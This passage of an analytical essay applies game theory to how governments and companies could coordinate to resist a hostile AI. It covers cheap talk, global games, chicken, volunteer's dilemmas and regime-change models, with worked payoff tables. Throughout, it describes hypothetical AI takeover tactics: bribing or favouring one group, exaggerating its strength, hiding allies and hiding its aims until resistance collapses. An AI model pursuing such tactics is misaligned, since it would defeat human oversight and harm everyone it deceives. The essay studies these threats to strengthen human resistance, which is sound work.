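The simplest reassurance is to say "I will resist." The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such a promise may carry no information. Suppose A secretly plans to side with the AI. A gets 2.8 if B resists and only 2 if B doesn't, because B might stop the AI without A's help. So A wants B to resist whatever A plans to do, and will promise to resist either way. B therefore can't tell from the promise whether A will keep it.

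*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) gives Aumann's example, where R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0. A player who trusts an empty promise gets 0 instead of 7, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the player is at least 7/8 confident that the other will cooperate. Harsanyi once thought that rational players would choose the equilibrium that was better for everyone, but Aumann's arguments helped persuade him to select equilibria by risk dominance alone.

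The economist Joseph Farrell replied that it matters whether A decides before or after speaking. If A has already decided to side with the AI, Aumann's objection is compelling. But if A decides after speaking, it should consider how B will respond to the promise. If B believes the promise, A gets 7.2 by keeping it and 2.8 by breaking it. Farrell and Matthew Rabin call a message like this self-committing, meaning that the sender wants to carry it out if the other side believes it. A promise to resist is not self-committing in a prisoner's dilemma, where A would break it even if B believed it.

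As Charness notes, both arguments are consistent, because the outcome depends on whether B believes A and whether A expects to be believed. Farrell and Rabin suspected that in practice people would use such talk to reach the better outcome. Promises often help in laboratory games, but Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that promises help much less when T is greater than P.

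A small deposit is enough to make the promise informative in this case. A traitor gains only 0.8 (T minus P) by persuading B to resist. If a group that promises to resist and then sides with the AI immediately loses a deposit worth 1, a traitor does better to promise nothing. It can get at most 1.8 by lying, but 2 if it stays silent and both it and B side with the AI. A group that makes the promise is then probably sincere. The deposit also lowers what that group would get by siding with the AI, which reduces its own required confidence from 51% to 40%.

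Aumann's objection doesn't apply if a lone resister has no chance, because T then equals P and a traitor gains nothing by lying. It also fails if the penalty for helping an AI that loses is above 8, because a traitor would then rather discourage B than encourage it. But penalties that harsh also make the AI's existing helpers more determined, so the deposit looks like the better tool.

### When each group makes its own estimate

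So far, we have assumed that both groups know the payoffs exactly, in which case a stag hunt can end in either of two ways. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) shows that even slight uncertainty about the payoffs can leave only one of these outcomes. In a global game, each player privately receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs.

Morris and Shin work through a two-player investment example, which we can apply to two groups deciding whether to resist an AI or side with it. Let θ be how favourable conditions are for resisting. Compared with siding with the AI, resisting is worth θ if the other group resists and θ − 1 if it doesn't. Resisting is dominant if θ is above 1, siding with the AI is dominant if θ is below 0, and in between the game is a stag hunt. Each group's estimate is θ plus its own random error, and the groups have no other information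 about θ.

A group whose estimate is below 0 will side with the AI. A group whose estimate is exactly 0 thinks the other group's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so it sees at least a 50% chance that the other will side with the AI. Resisting is therefore worth at most 0 − ½, and this group sides with the AI too. So do groups with estimates slightly above 0, which gives groups with estimates a little higher reason to do the same.

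The argument continues upwards until it reaches ½, where a 50% chance of being let down gives resisting an expected payoff of zero. A similar argument starts from estimates above 1, where groups certainly resist, and works down to ½. So a group resists if its estimate is above ½ and sides with the AI if its estimate is below ½. This holds however small the errors are, provided each group thinks the extreme cases are possible.

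In this example the required confidence is 1 − θ, so at the cutoff of ½ neither equilibrium is safer than the other. Van Damme and Carlsson proved more generally that in games with two players and two choices, the players have to make the risk-dominant choice as the errors become very small.

By this standard, two groups that need to be 51% sure of each other will side with the AI and get 2 each instead of 7.2. If the loss to resisters were 3.8 instead of 4, the required confidence would be just under 50%, and both would resist. Nobody could measure the loss that finely, and few governments would reason through so many steps. But the theory gives a reason to reduce the required confidence even when resisting together is already an equilibrium, because that affects which equilibrium people are likely to reach.

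With many players, Morris and Shin's rule is to treat every possible share of others resisting as equally likely and choose the option with the higher average payoff. In the earlier stag hunt with 101 people, the payoff to resisting rose from 0 to 8 as more of the others resisted, and the payoff to siding with the AI rose from 2 to 4. The averages are 4 for resisting and 3 for siding with the AI, so everyone would resist.

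Only one outcome is possible if private information is accurate enough compared with public information. If people rely heavily on the same public news, each can be fairly sure what the others will do, and both outcomes become possible again. Even when only one outcome is possible, public news has an outsized effect, which Morris and Shin call the publicity multiplier. If the public and private signals both have a standard deviation of 1, their formula implies that an undecided player gives public news up to about twice the weight it deserves as evidence. A government with encouraging evidence of its own might therefore give up after bad public news, because it expects its allies to be discouraged.

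### How strong an AI could people bring down?

Economists also use global games to study revolutions, bank runs and attacks on currencies. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) set out a basic version in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*. Each person in a large population can attack a regime or do nothing, and the regime falls if the share who attack is at least θ, the regime's strength. Attackers lose k whether or not the regime falls and gain 1 if it does, while those who do nothing get 0 either way. Attacking is therefore worthwhile for anyone who thinks the regime has at least a probability k of falling, so k is the required confidence.

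If everyone knew the regime's strength, θ, and it lay between 0 and 1, the regime could either fall or survive. But if people have only very precise private information about θ, the regime falls if θ is below 1 − k and survives if it is above. This is because a person on the borderline between attacking and not attacking considers every share of attackers equally likely. They therefore think the chance that this share will reach θ is 1 − θ. They are undecided when this chance equals k, so the borderline strength is 1 − k.

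If the required confidence is 51%, people would stop an AI only if the share of them needed to stop it was at most 49%. If the required confidence is 62%, that limit falls to 38%. An AI that 45% of people could stop would therefore be stopped in the first case but survive in the second. An AI that took 60% to stop would survive in both, although everyone who took part would gain if they all resisted.

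In this version, only attackers benefit from the regime's fall, so nobody is tempted to free-ride. In Edmond (2011), *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, everyone benefits. As in the earlier example where 60 resisters out of 100 were needed, people will then attack only if they gain something extra from taking part in a victory. Edmond suggests that this could be avoiding the shame of not having taken part, or avoiding reprisals against collaborators.

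People may get several chances to resist. If a regime survives an attack, people learn that it wasn't very weak, which makes them less willing to attack again. Angeletos and colleagues found that after the first attack there is always an equilibrium in which nobody ever attacks again. New attacks can become possible once people have enough new information, but the regime's strength doesn't determine when they happen or how many there are. A failed attempt to shut down an AI could discourage later attempts for a long time, especially if nobody could tell how close it came to succeeding.

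A regime can also interfere with the evidence. In Edmond's model, it can secretly use resources to make itself look stronger than it is. Citizens know it may be doing this and try to allow for it. But when each citizen's information is very precise, nearly every regime that isn't certain to fall survives, even if people have almost nothing to lose by attacking. Without the manipulation, nearly every regime that a full uprising could overthrow would fall under the same conditions.

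There are two reasons for this. Regimes of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts, so citizens who don't know how strong their regime is don't know how much to discount its claims. And when information is precise, citizens' estimates lie close together, so a small exaggeration can push many of them across the borderline at once. Edmond shows that if the citizens could act as one, they would work out the regime's true strength and overthrow it whenever they could. The manipulation works because each citizen has to guess what the others will conclude.

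More reliable media have the opposite effect to more plentiful information. If the unit cost of exaggeration is constant in the model, a given percentage increase in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same increase in quantity. If that cost instead rises with the amount of exaggeration and information is imprecise, the regime would do better if it could bind itself not to exaggerate. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) finds that openly taking steps to deter an attack can also backfire. When people's private information is imprecise, this helps a strong defender but hurts a weak one.

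An AI that wrote much of what people read could probably exaggerate its strength with little effort, which makes the manipulation more dangerous in Edmond's model. A shared assessment from evaluators whom the AI could not influence would help people act together, but more of the AI's material would not help them. The model covers only a regime that wants to look strong, whereas an AI that was still hiding its intentions would want to look harmless.

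### Agreeing to resist, but on whose terms?

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas are really stag hunts, because people meet repeatedly, care about their reputations, can sign enforceable contracts or know a good deal about how the others think. Any of these can make cooperation an equilibrium, but people still have to trust each other to reach it.

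In Skyrms's example, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a 60% chance of continuing after each round, and players either always defect or cooperate until the other defects. Over the whole game, two cooperators get 7.5 each and two defectors get 5 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 7, and the cooperator gets 4. The repeated game is a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice only if a player is more than two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but a cautious player would still defect.

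One commenter objected that either game can be played repeatedly and that their payoffs are what distinguish them. Demski replied that a repeated game is a different game, with its own strategies and payoffs. Another commenter objected that people are mortal, so the game must have a last round. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy answered that this is a problem only if people know when the last round comes. Even if they do know, she added, players who cooperate in a very long game are close to an equilibrium, since neither can gain much by changing strategy.

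A third commenter tested the post on five examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma. Climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race fitted Demski's view well. Advertising did not, mostly because the law stops rival companies from agreeing to advertise less. Doping in sport remained a prisoner's dilemma for each athlete, with an authority to punish cheats, but the negotiations over that authority's rules fitted Demski's view. Resistance to an AI could resemble any of these examples. Governments that talk openly and expect to deal with each other for decades are in a good position to cooperate, but groups that the AI can keep from communicating, or that face a single decisive struggle, may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

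Demski also claims that most stag hunts involve several stags. People agree that they should hunt together but disagree about which animal to hunt. In Demski's example, Alice and Bob want to meet at a pub. If they both go to Alice's favourite, she gets a payoff of 20 and he gets 10. The payoffs are reversed if they both go to Bob's. If they go to different pubs, neither gets more than 2. Each has a reason to insist on their own favourite, so they may fail to meet.

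Groups resisting an AI would have more serious things to argue about, such as who is in command, whose data centres to shut down first and who controls the remaining AI systems afterwards. Suppose the groups in the stag hunt have two possible plans, one that favours A and one that favours B. If both follow the same plan, it is worth 8.2 to the group it favours and 6.2 to the other, so the average is still 7.2. If they follow different plans, each does as badly as if it had resisted alone.

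| | B follows A's plan | B follows B's plan | B sides with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A follows A's plan** | 8.2, 6.2 | −2.6, −2.6 | −2.6, 2.8 |
| **A follows B's plan** | −2.6, −2.6 | 6.2, 8.2 | −2.6, 2.8 |
| **A sides with the AI** | 2.8, −2.6 | 2.8, −2.6 | 2, 2 |

Now suppose A is certain that B will resist but thinks B is equally likely to follow either plan. If A follows its own plan, it gets 8.2 half the time and −2.6 the other half, for an average of 2.8. It would get the same by siding with the AI, so any doubt about whether B will resist makes siding with the AI the better choice. Resistance can therefore fail even when A is almost certain that B is willing to resist, because they haven't agreed on which plan to follow.

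Talking can solve this if the groups bargain sensibly. Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, study players who each have a private preference among joint plans and can talk before they act. If the players make only agreements that they would have no common reason to renegotiate, they always follow the same plan, and they choose the one they both prefer whenever there is one. They only have to say which plan they prefer, not how strongly. When A and B disagree, they could choose a plan by tossing a coin in public, which would be worth 7.2 on average to each.

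But a group that accepts any plan better than siding with the AI is easy to exploit. If A knows that B will do this, A can demand terms that leave B with barely more than the 2.8 it would get by siding while A resists. Demski therefore recommends having a standard of fairness and sometimes turning down deals that fall short of it, without refusing cooperation altogether. Two groups with different standards will then lose some of the possible gain, but they lose less the closer their standards are. In a struggle with an AI, even a small chance of refusal could be disastrous, so governments have a strong reason to negotiate the terms of a joint response early, while a breakdown in the talks would still be harmless.

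### The civil rights movement as an assurance game

Dennis Chong's account of the American civil rights movement is the most detailed application of the stag hunt to a real struggle. In *Public-Spirited Collective Action*, the opening chapter of *Collective Action and the Civil Rights Movement*, Chong starts from Olson's free-rider problem. Black Americans would benefit from the right to vote or to attend a desegregated school whether or not they joined the movement, and an ordinary activist could not noticeably change the result.

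Chong answers that activists live in communities and will have to deal with each other again. In Chong's framework, people value honour and reputation only for the benefits these later bring, but the benefits can be large. Neighbours respect people who take part and may be less willing to help those who let the others down. Chong therefore argues that a prisoner's dilemma often becomes an assurance game when people play it within a continuing community. People want to take part if enough others do, because their absence would then look worst. The pleasure of belonging to a successful movement has the same effect.

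If this is right, past successes should make people more confident in each other. *Assurance game* (2009), a post on the philosophy of social science, lists a shared history of successful collective action as one thing that encourages more of it. In *A Retrospective on the Civil Rights Movement*, the sociologist Aldon Morris (1999) credits mass nonviolent direct action with defeating legal segregation in the South, and says other movements in the United States and abroad took it as a model. His account is compatible with Chong's, because Morris is explaining why the protests worked and Chong is explaining why people joined them. Chong also uses changes in the assurance game to explain the movement's decline, when some activists were satisfied with what they had won and others were disappointed.

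Chong's mechanism needs a community that can see who takes part. During a bus boycott, anyone in town could see who was still riding. Neighbours would find it much harder to see who had accepted a secret payment from an AI, and someone the AI had made rich might no longer need their good opinion. Reputation is therefore likely to work best for visible acts of resistance, such as a strike at a data centre or a company's public shutdown of its own systems. The civil rights movement could also build confidence over many campaigns and survive the ones that failed. Against an AI that is gaining power, people would have to build most of that confidence beforehand, through smaller joint actions whose failure they could survive.

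## Chicken: a few resisters are enough

Expecting others to resist helps in a stag hunt, but it can do harm if one or two groups could stop the AI without everyone else. Suppose either of two companies could cut off the AI's electricity. Each would rather the other did it, but would act alone if the AI would otherwise win. The companies are playing chicken. Officials who can order a shutdown, or engineers who can carry one out, might face the same choice.

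### All or nothing

Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward argued in 1982 that chicken often describes public goods better than the prisoner's dilemma. People can enjoy a public good whether or not they helped to provide it. Taylor and Ward were interested in "lumpy" goods, such as a bridge, which are provided whole or not at all. If people can provide a good in tiny amounts, each contribution brings the contributor only a tiny benefit, which may be too small to justify contributing. But because half a bridge is useless, whoever makes the contribution that completes it gains the benefit of the whole bridge. People may therefore contribute if the project would otherwise fail, and leave it to others if it wouldn't.

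Hovi quotes their view that many natural resources are somewhat lumpy. People can exploit a lake or a fishery up to a critical level without much harm, but beyond that it loses most of its value. Human control over an advanced AI might be similar, since people may either keep it or lose it altogether.

Lumpiness alone doesn't produce chicken, since a good that needs everyone's contribution leads to an assurance game. Chicken can also arise without lumpiness. In Hovi's example, any one of the neighbours who share a snowy road would clear it alone if necessary, but once one has, the others see no reason to do more.

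### Two groups that could each do the job

In the earlier two-group case, one group resisting alone has a 70% chance of stopping the AI, and both together have an 80% chance. A group gets 7.6 if it sides with the AI while the other resists (T), 7.2 if both resist (R), 5.8 if it resists alone (S) and 2 if both side with the AI (P).

Besides the two equilibria in which only one group resists, there is the mixed equilibrium, in which each group resists with a probability p that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices:

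7.2p + 5.8(1 − p) = 7.6p + 2(1 − p)

The solution is 19/21, or about 0.90. Both groups then resist 82% of the time, only one does 17% of the time, and neither does about 1%. Each group gets 7.07 on average. The AI is stopped 78% of the time, more often than when exactly one group resists, so uncertainty about who will act does little harm in this case.

But reports that others will resist can weaken resistance. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B will resist. Resisting is then worth 6.92 to A, and siding with the AI is worth 6.48. If reports of B's preparations raise A's estimate to 95%, siding becomes the better choice, at 7.32 against 7.13. If B hears similar reports about A, both side with the AI and get 2 each. Researchers have also found that people stayed home from a real protest when they expected others to turn out.

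In a stag hunt, an AI could therefore discourage resistance by announcing how many allies it had. In chicken, that announcement might provoke someone to resist, so the AI would do better to hide its allies and let each group believe that another group was about to resist.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a version of chicken for any number of people, in which one volunteer is enough to provide a good for the whole group. Each of N people gains U from the good, and a volunteer loses K, which is less than U. For a potential resister, K includes the danger of resisting and the loss of the reward that the AI would have given.

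A volunteer gets U − K for certain. Anyone else gets U unless all N − 1 others hold back too. If each person holds back with probability x, people are indifferent when K = U·x^(N − 1). Solving for x gives (K/U)^(1/(N − 1)), and the chance that nobody acts is

(K/U)^(N/(N − 1))

The table shows the results if volunteering costs a fifth of the benefit.

| Number of people | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
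|---|---|---|
| **2** | 80% | 4% |
| **5** | 33% | 13% |
| **10** | 16% | 17% |
| **100** | 1.6% | 19.7% |

Adding people makes failure more likely, even though any one of them could prevent it, but the chance of failure never exceeds K/U, which is 20% here. People also gain nothing on average from having other potential volunteers, because each person's expected payoff is U − K, the same as for someone who always volunteers. Diekmann linked the game to the diffusion of responsibility, in which witnesses to an emergency leave it to one another to help.

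Experiments support only part of this theory. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), people played the game once, with a benefit of €10 and a cost of €5 or €8 for volunteering. In groups of about 100, roughly a fifth volunteered, although the mixed equilibrium predicts less than 1%. All 16 groups with 15 or more members had at least one volunteer, but groups of three had one only 67% of the time when volunteering cost €5 and 41% when it cost €8. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

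One explanation is that some people want to be the one who helps. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) asked people whether they would give up $1 or $4 to help an unlucky member of their group, when one helper was enough. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, depending on the cost and on whether helpers were named publicly. If 15% of people are like this, a random group of three has a 39% chance of including at least one, and a group of 20 has a 96% chance.

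This is encouraging if thousands of people could each stop an AI. But when helpers were anonymous, raising the cost of helping from $1 to $4 increased the share of people who refused to help even when nobody else could, from 21% to 40%. People who resist an AI could lose their careers or their lives. There may also be only a few people who could stop it, and the AI could bribe or remove those who seemed most willing to act.

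### Committing early not to resist

In chicken, a player gains by being the first to rule out resisting. Suppose A publicly hands its data centres to the AI and can't take them back. B now gets 5.8 by resisting and 2 by siding with the AI, so B resists and A gets 7.6. The FAO chapter describes this as the power of whoever moves first. The commitment works only if the other player sees it and can't mistake its meaning.

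B has the same incentive, so both groups may hurry to commit. This race is itself a game of chicken, played before the first one, because each group gains by committing alone, but if both commit at once, nobody is left to resist. Suppose that if neither commits, they play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each a payoff of 7.07. A then gains from committing only if it thinks the chance that B is also committing is below about 12%.

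Taylor and Ward recognised that in a larger group, too many people might commit themselves in this way. If ten companies could each stop an AI, nine could safely rule out resisting if the tenth knew it was the only one left, but each company would want to be among the nine. Secret deals with the AI would make this more dangerous, because the tenth company might still believe that others were free to act.

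Groups also differ in how easily they can refuse to help. In another example from the FAO chapter, a rich and a poor farmer depend on the same irrigation canals. The rich farmer has other assets and can risk neglecting the canals. The poor farmer maintains them alone because he would be ruined if they failed. An AI could create a similar inequality by credibly promising safety to one group, leaving the others to resist because they had no such alternative.

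### States that pass the buck

In political science, balancing means that states arm themselves or form alliances against a threat, and buck-passing means that a state leaves this to others. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) gives two motives for buck-passing. A state may want to avoid the burden of balancing, or may expect to gain strength relative to the other powers while they fight each other.

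Christensen and Snyder explain why European states passed the buck before the Second World War but rushed to support their allies before the First. In the 1930s, leaders believed defenders had the advantage. They expected war to be expensive and thought their allies could hold out for a while, so leaving the fighting to an ally seemed fairly safe. Before 1914, leaders believed attackers had the advantage. They thought an ally might collapse quickly, so they felt they had to join in immediately. Christensen and Snyder argue that leaders misjudged the military situation in both periods. Governments could make the same mistake as the leaders of the 1930s if they overestimated how easily someone else could stop an AI.

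However, the 1930s are only a partial example of chicken. *Balancing as a commitment problem* (Savic and Shirkey, 2017) describes how France responded when German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936. France had 651,000 soldiers on paper but had properly trained only 195,000, and its generals expected to lose a long war. Britain had already told France that the Rhineland was not a vital British interest. Belgium, Poland and Czechoslovakia declared their loyalty to France but waited for it to move first. In 1938, Poland's foreign minister promised to fight Germany if France did, but he didn't expect France to fight and planned to use the crisis to take territory from Czechoslovakia.

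In chicken, a state that expects nobody else to resist will resist alone. Poland instead prepared to profit from the aggression, as a player in a stag hunt does after losing confidence in the others. France also held back largely because it doubted its allies. Savic and Shirkey conclude that Britain and France mainly passed the buck to their own future selves, hoping to fight later when they were better armed. They think the 1930s fit poorly with Parent and Rosato's view that buck-passing is rare among great powers.

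Savic and Shirkey also argue that uncertainty about a rising power's strength does more damage than uncertainty about its intentions. If states know how strong it is, they know how large a coalition they need and can build one while they learn what it intends. If they don't know, they are more likely to gamble that others will manage without them. By this argument, accurate tests of what an AI can do would make buck-passing less likely, even if nobody yet knew the AI's goals.

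### Deciding who bears the cost

The simplest remedy is to name the group that will resist. In chicken, this arrangement needs no outside enforcement, because the named group would rather resist alone than let the AI win. The groups could also toss a coin to decide who resists. In the FAO chapter's earlier example of two fishermen who need to lobby against foreign trawlers, agreeing to toss a coin gives each an average payoff of 8. If they choose independently in the mixed equilibrium, each averages 7.33, and one time in nine nobody lobbies.

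In the two-group case, choosing one resister by coin toss does worse than the mixed equilibrium. Each group's average payoff falls from 7.07 to 6.7, and the chance of stopping the AI falls from 78% to 70%. A second group resisting the AI improves the odds of success, whereas a second fisherman only shares the cost of lobbying. Naming a single resister therefore makes most sense when one is almost certain to succeed, or when there are so many potential resisters that everyone might leave it to someone else.

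The named group, A, might fail to act, so the others may want a backup, B. But if A knows that B will resist whenever A doesn't, A gains 1.8 by ignoring its duty and siding with the AI. An immediate penalty of more than 1.8 would prevent this.

If the AI makes several attempts, the groups can take turns resisting. They can also agree that both will resist every time. This agreement is easier to maintain than in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation breaks down if everyone knows which round is the last. In chicken, the groups can punish a group that breaks the agreement by leaving it to resist alone in the remaining rounds. The FAO chapter shows how this works for two fishermen deciding how many boats to send out. In the two-group case, a group that sides with the AI in the second-last round gains 0.4, but in the last round it gets 5.8 instead of the 7.07 it would get in the mixed equilibrium.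 This deters any group that values the last round at least a third as much as the second-last.

Compensation can bring in a second resister. If A is already resisting, B loses 0.4 by joining and A gains 1.4. If A paid B 0.9, each would be better off by 0.5. But B would want a guarantee, since A might not pay once the AI had lost.

Sharing the burden only among those who resist can backfire. Hovi describes fishermen who want a lighthouse and agree to divide its cost equally among whoever contributes. If the lighthouse costs more than it is worth to any one of them, nobody wants to be the only contributor. If somebody did agree to pay, the others would have no selfish reason to join. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, even though each share would be small if they all contributed. An agreement to share the burden of resisting an AI should therefore also place part of it on those who stay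 away.

A powerful state might try to lead by resisting first. In a stag hunt, this can encourage others to follow, but in chicken it makes siding with the AI safer for them. The FAO chapter describes another form of leadership, in which the stronger party sets up fines for all free-riders, including itself. If a group that sides with the AI while the other resists has to pay the resister more than 0.4, each group does better by resisting, whatever the other does. The chapter notes that a strong party can also use such rules to make weaker ones work for its benefit, so smaller states would have reason to ask for a say in the terms.

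Penalties after a victory also work better than in a prisoner's dilemma, where they could never make resisting dominant. Here each group is already willing to resist alone, so the penalty only has to stop it from siding with the AI while the other resists, and any penalty above 0.57 does that. Public honours are less effective. Bergstrom and colleagues found that naming helpers publicly raised the share who volunteered immediately from 22% to 36% when helping cost $1, but only from 15% to 19% when it cost $4.

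### If the AI grows stronger while people wait

People in a game of chicken often wait to see whether someone else will act. Waiting is reasonable only if they can still act effectively when nobody else does. Suppose each month of delay lowers the chance of stopping the AI by 15 percentage points, whether one group resists or both do. The table treats each month as a separate game, with the same reward and losses as before.

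| Delay | R | T | S | P | Game | Chance that neither resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7.2 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 2 | Chicken | 1% |
| **One month** | 5.1 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 2 | Chicken | 19% |
| **Two months** | 3.0 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | 100% |

The chances for chicken come from the mixed equilibrium. After two months, a lone resister has a 40% chance of success, below the 43% needed to break even. Neither group will then act alone, so a plan that relies on a resister of last resort no longer works. Chicken describes resistance to this AI only during the first two of the three months.

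A second chance to resist doesn't necessarily help. Suppose both groups know this timetable, and that if neither resists immediately, both can choose again after a month. Holding back now looks less dangerous, because the second month's game is worth 4.5 to each group instead of the 2 they would get if the AI won at once. The probability that each group resists immediately therefore falls from 90% to 77%. The chance that neither ever resists is still about 1%, but the chance of stopping the AI falls from 78% to 75% because some of the resistance comes late.

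People do tend to wait. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all of them. About 84% of the groups succeeded, and in roughly two-thirds of those, the investor acted only in the last moments. The players knew when their time would run out, but governments facing an AI probably wouldn't know when a lone resister's chances were about to fall below the break-even point, and could miss it while waiting for one another. They could set their own deadline by agreeing beforehand that the named group has to act once the AI shows a measurable sign of growing power, such as control of a certain amount of computing capacity.

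## How the AI's growing strength and its offers change the game

As an AI gains power, people's chances of stopping it change, so the same two groups may face different games a few months apart. The AI can also change the game by choosing whom to reward. Researchers have studied such rewards in some detail, because rulers have long kept power by sharing the spoils with some of their subjects. They have written less about growing strength, so we begin with our own payoff model.

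### From chicken to deadlock

We keep the values from the earlier cases, including a reward of 2 for siding with the AI and a loss of 4 for resisters if it wins, and change only the odds as the AI grows stronger.

| One group resists (q1) | Both resist (q2) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 7.2 | 7.6 | 2 | 5.8 | Chicken |
| 10% | 80% | 7.2 | 2.8 | 2 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |
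| 2% | 20% | −1.2 | 2.2 | 2 | −3.7 | Deadlock |

The first two rows are the earlier cases of the power supply and the two groups' data centres. By the third row, the AI also runs on machines elsewhere, and even a joint shutdown would probably miss some of them. Neither group then wants to resist, even if the other group does too, because resisting together is worth −1.2 and siding with the AI together is worth 2.

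If q2 stays at 80% while q1 falls, the game passes through a stage between chicken and stag hunt in which resisting is dominant. This stage lasts while q1 is between 65% and 43%. At 50%, for example, a group gets 7.2 by joining the other's resistance and 6 by leaving the other to resist alone, and it gets 3 by resisting alone and 2 if both side with the AI. The other group has become too weak to rely on, but fighting alone is still better than letting the AI win. So for a while the AI's growth makes people more willing to resist. Two governments that were ready to act at this stage, whatever the other did, would each need to trust the other once q1 fell below 43%, and they might not expect that change.

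They would need only a little trust at first. The table shows how the required confidence rises as the AI gets stronger.

| q1 | q2 | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 17% |
| 10% | 80% | 51% |
| 10% | 70% | 61% |
| 10% | 60% | 74% |
| 10% | 50% | 96% |

All five rows are stag hunts. In the last one, resistance is still an equilibrium, but it is so risky that hardly anyone would choose it. Resistance could therefore collapse well before the game became a deadlock.

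### Other paths

The groups reach a stag hunt if the AI becomes able to survive an attack by one of them while both together can still stop it. If the chances of success for a lone attack and a joint attack fall at the same rate, the groups may never face a stag hunt. In the earlier example, where each month of delay lowered both chances by 15 percentage points, the groups were in a game of chicken for about 54 days, then a prisoner's dilemma for about 20 days, and then a deadlock.

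The path through the stag hunt can also include a short prisoner's dilemma. If q1 and q2 fall steadily from their values in the second row of the first table to those in the third, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only while q2 is between about 46% and 43%.

The AI's offers may also change as it grows. If it could double the reward to 4, the groups would prefer resisting together to siding together only if q2 was above 57%, instead of 43%, so the deadlock would arrive sooner. But an AI that was almost sure to win would need less help and might stop offering a reward. The deadlock in the third row would remain even then, because siding together would be worth 0 and resisting together would still be worth −1.2, since the AI punishes resisters if it wins.

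Some of the AI's strength would come from the people helping it. *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (Tyson and Smith, 2016) models a regime with both opponents and supporters. A large enough attack by the opponents brings the regime down, but the supporters can make it harder to topple. Each camp's choices affect what the other wants to do.

Suppose a third group accepts the AI's offer and gives it computers in another country, which reduces A and B's joint chance from 80% to 50%. If q1 stays at 10%, A and B each have to be 96% sure that the other will resist, up from 51%. The AI has made joint resistance very unlikely without offering A or B anything new.

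### What this means for timing

A plan made for one stage can fail in the next. If the groups have chosen A as the only resister, B may not have prepared by the time A can no longer resist alone. The groups would do better to prepare for joint resistance before then.

Building trust takes time, and the amount they need may rise in the meantime. Suppose A is 45% sure of B but needs to be 51% sure. After some months of talks and joint exercises, A is 60% sure, but q2 has dropped from 80% to 70%, so A now needs to be 61% sure and still sides with the AI. Either reassurance has to build trust fast enough to catch up with the rising requirement, or something has to slow the AI's growth.

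Deadlock isn't necessarily permanent. If engineers found a new way to shut down the AI and raised q2 from 20% to 50% in the third row of the first table, the groups would be in a stag hunt again. But each would have to be 87% sure that the other would resist, because a lone resister would still have almost no chance. Keeping the odds high is much easier than restoring both the odds and the trust later.

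An AI that understood all this would prefer to wait for the deadlock before it revealed its aims. But Carl Shulman gives reasons why some AIs might act early, such as the risk that newer systems will replace them, and an early attempt would leave people with a better game. People who can't measure the AI's strength may not know which stage they are in. They have reason to act on early evidence of hostility, even with some false alarms, if acting early requires little sacrifice and can be reversed.

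### The same reward, divided differently

Up to now, the AI has made both groups the same offer. It can often do better by favouring one of them.

In the stag hunt, resistance has a 10% chance of success if one group resists and an 80% chance if both do. Suppose the AI can offer rewards worth 8 in total. If it offers each group 4, each needs to be 72% sure that the other will resist, which makes resistance difficult but still possible. If it offers all 8 to B and nothing to A, B gets 8.2 by siding with the AI while A resists and 7.2 by resisting too. B now does better by siding with the AI whatever A does. A would need to be only 30% sure that B will resist, but it knows that B does better by siding with the AI. A gets −2.6 on average by resisting alone and 0 by giving up, so it gives up.

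An offer of just under 7 would make siding with the AI dominant for B. The AI doesn't have to offer A anything, because it has taken away the partner A needed. This wouldn't work in chicken, where A would respond to B's betrayal by resisting alone. Favouring one group is therefore most useful to an AI that is strong enough to survive resistance from one group but not yet from everyone.

### Weingast's ruler

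*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) uses a similar structure to explain why some rulers respect their citizens' rights. Citizens can restrain a ruler if they act together, but they are in different positions and may not agree on when to act. In a stable democracy, staying within the limits must be in the ruler's own interest. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) summarises the idea as treating constitutions as self-enforcing pacts among different citizens and groups.

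The simplest version has a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler moves first and can leave both groups alone, take from both, or take from one and share the proceeds with the other. The groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge the ruler or go along. A group gives something up to make a challenge, and the challenge works only if both groups join in.

The economists Cason and Mui turned this into a laboratory game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012). If the leader exploits nobody and neither responder challenges, the leader gets 6 and each responder gets 8. An exploited responder loses 6, but the leader gains only 3, because half of what the leader takes is destroyed. A leader who succeeds in exploiting both responders ends up with 12. A leader who exploits only one gives 1 of the 3 to the other responder and ends up with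 8. If both responders challenge, the leader gets nothing.

| Payoff to a responder | Other responder acquiesces | Other responder challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploited, acquiesces** | 2 | 2 |
| **Exploited, challenges** | 1 | 7 |
| **Favoured, acquiesces** | 9 | 9 |
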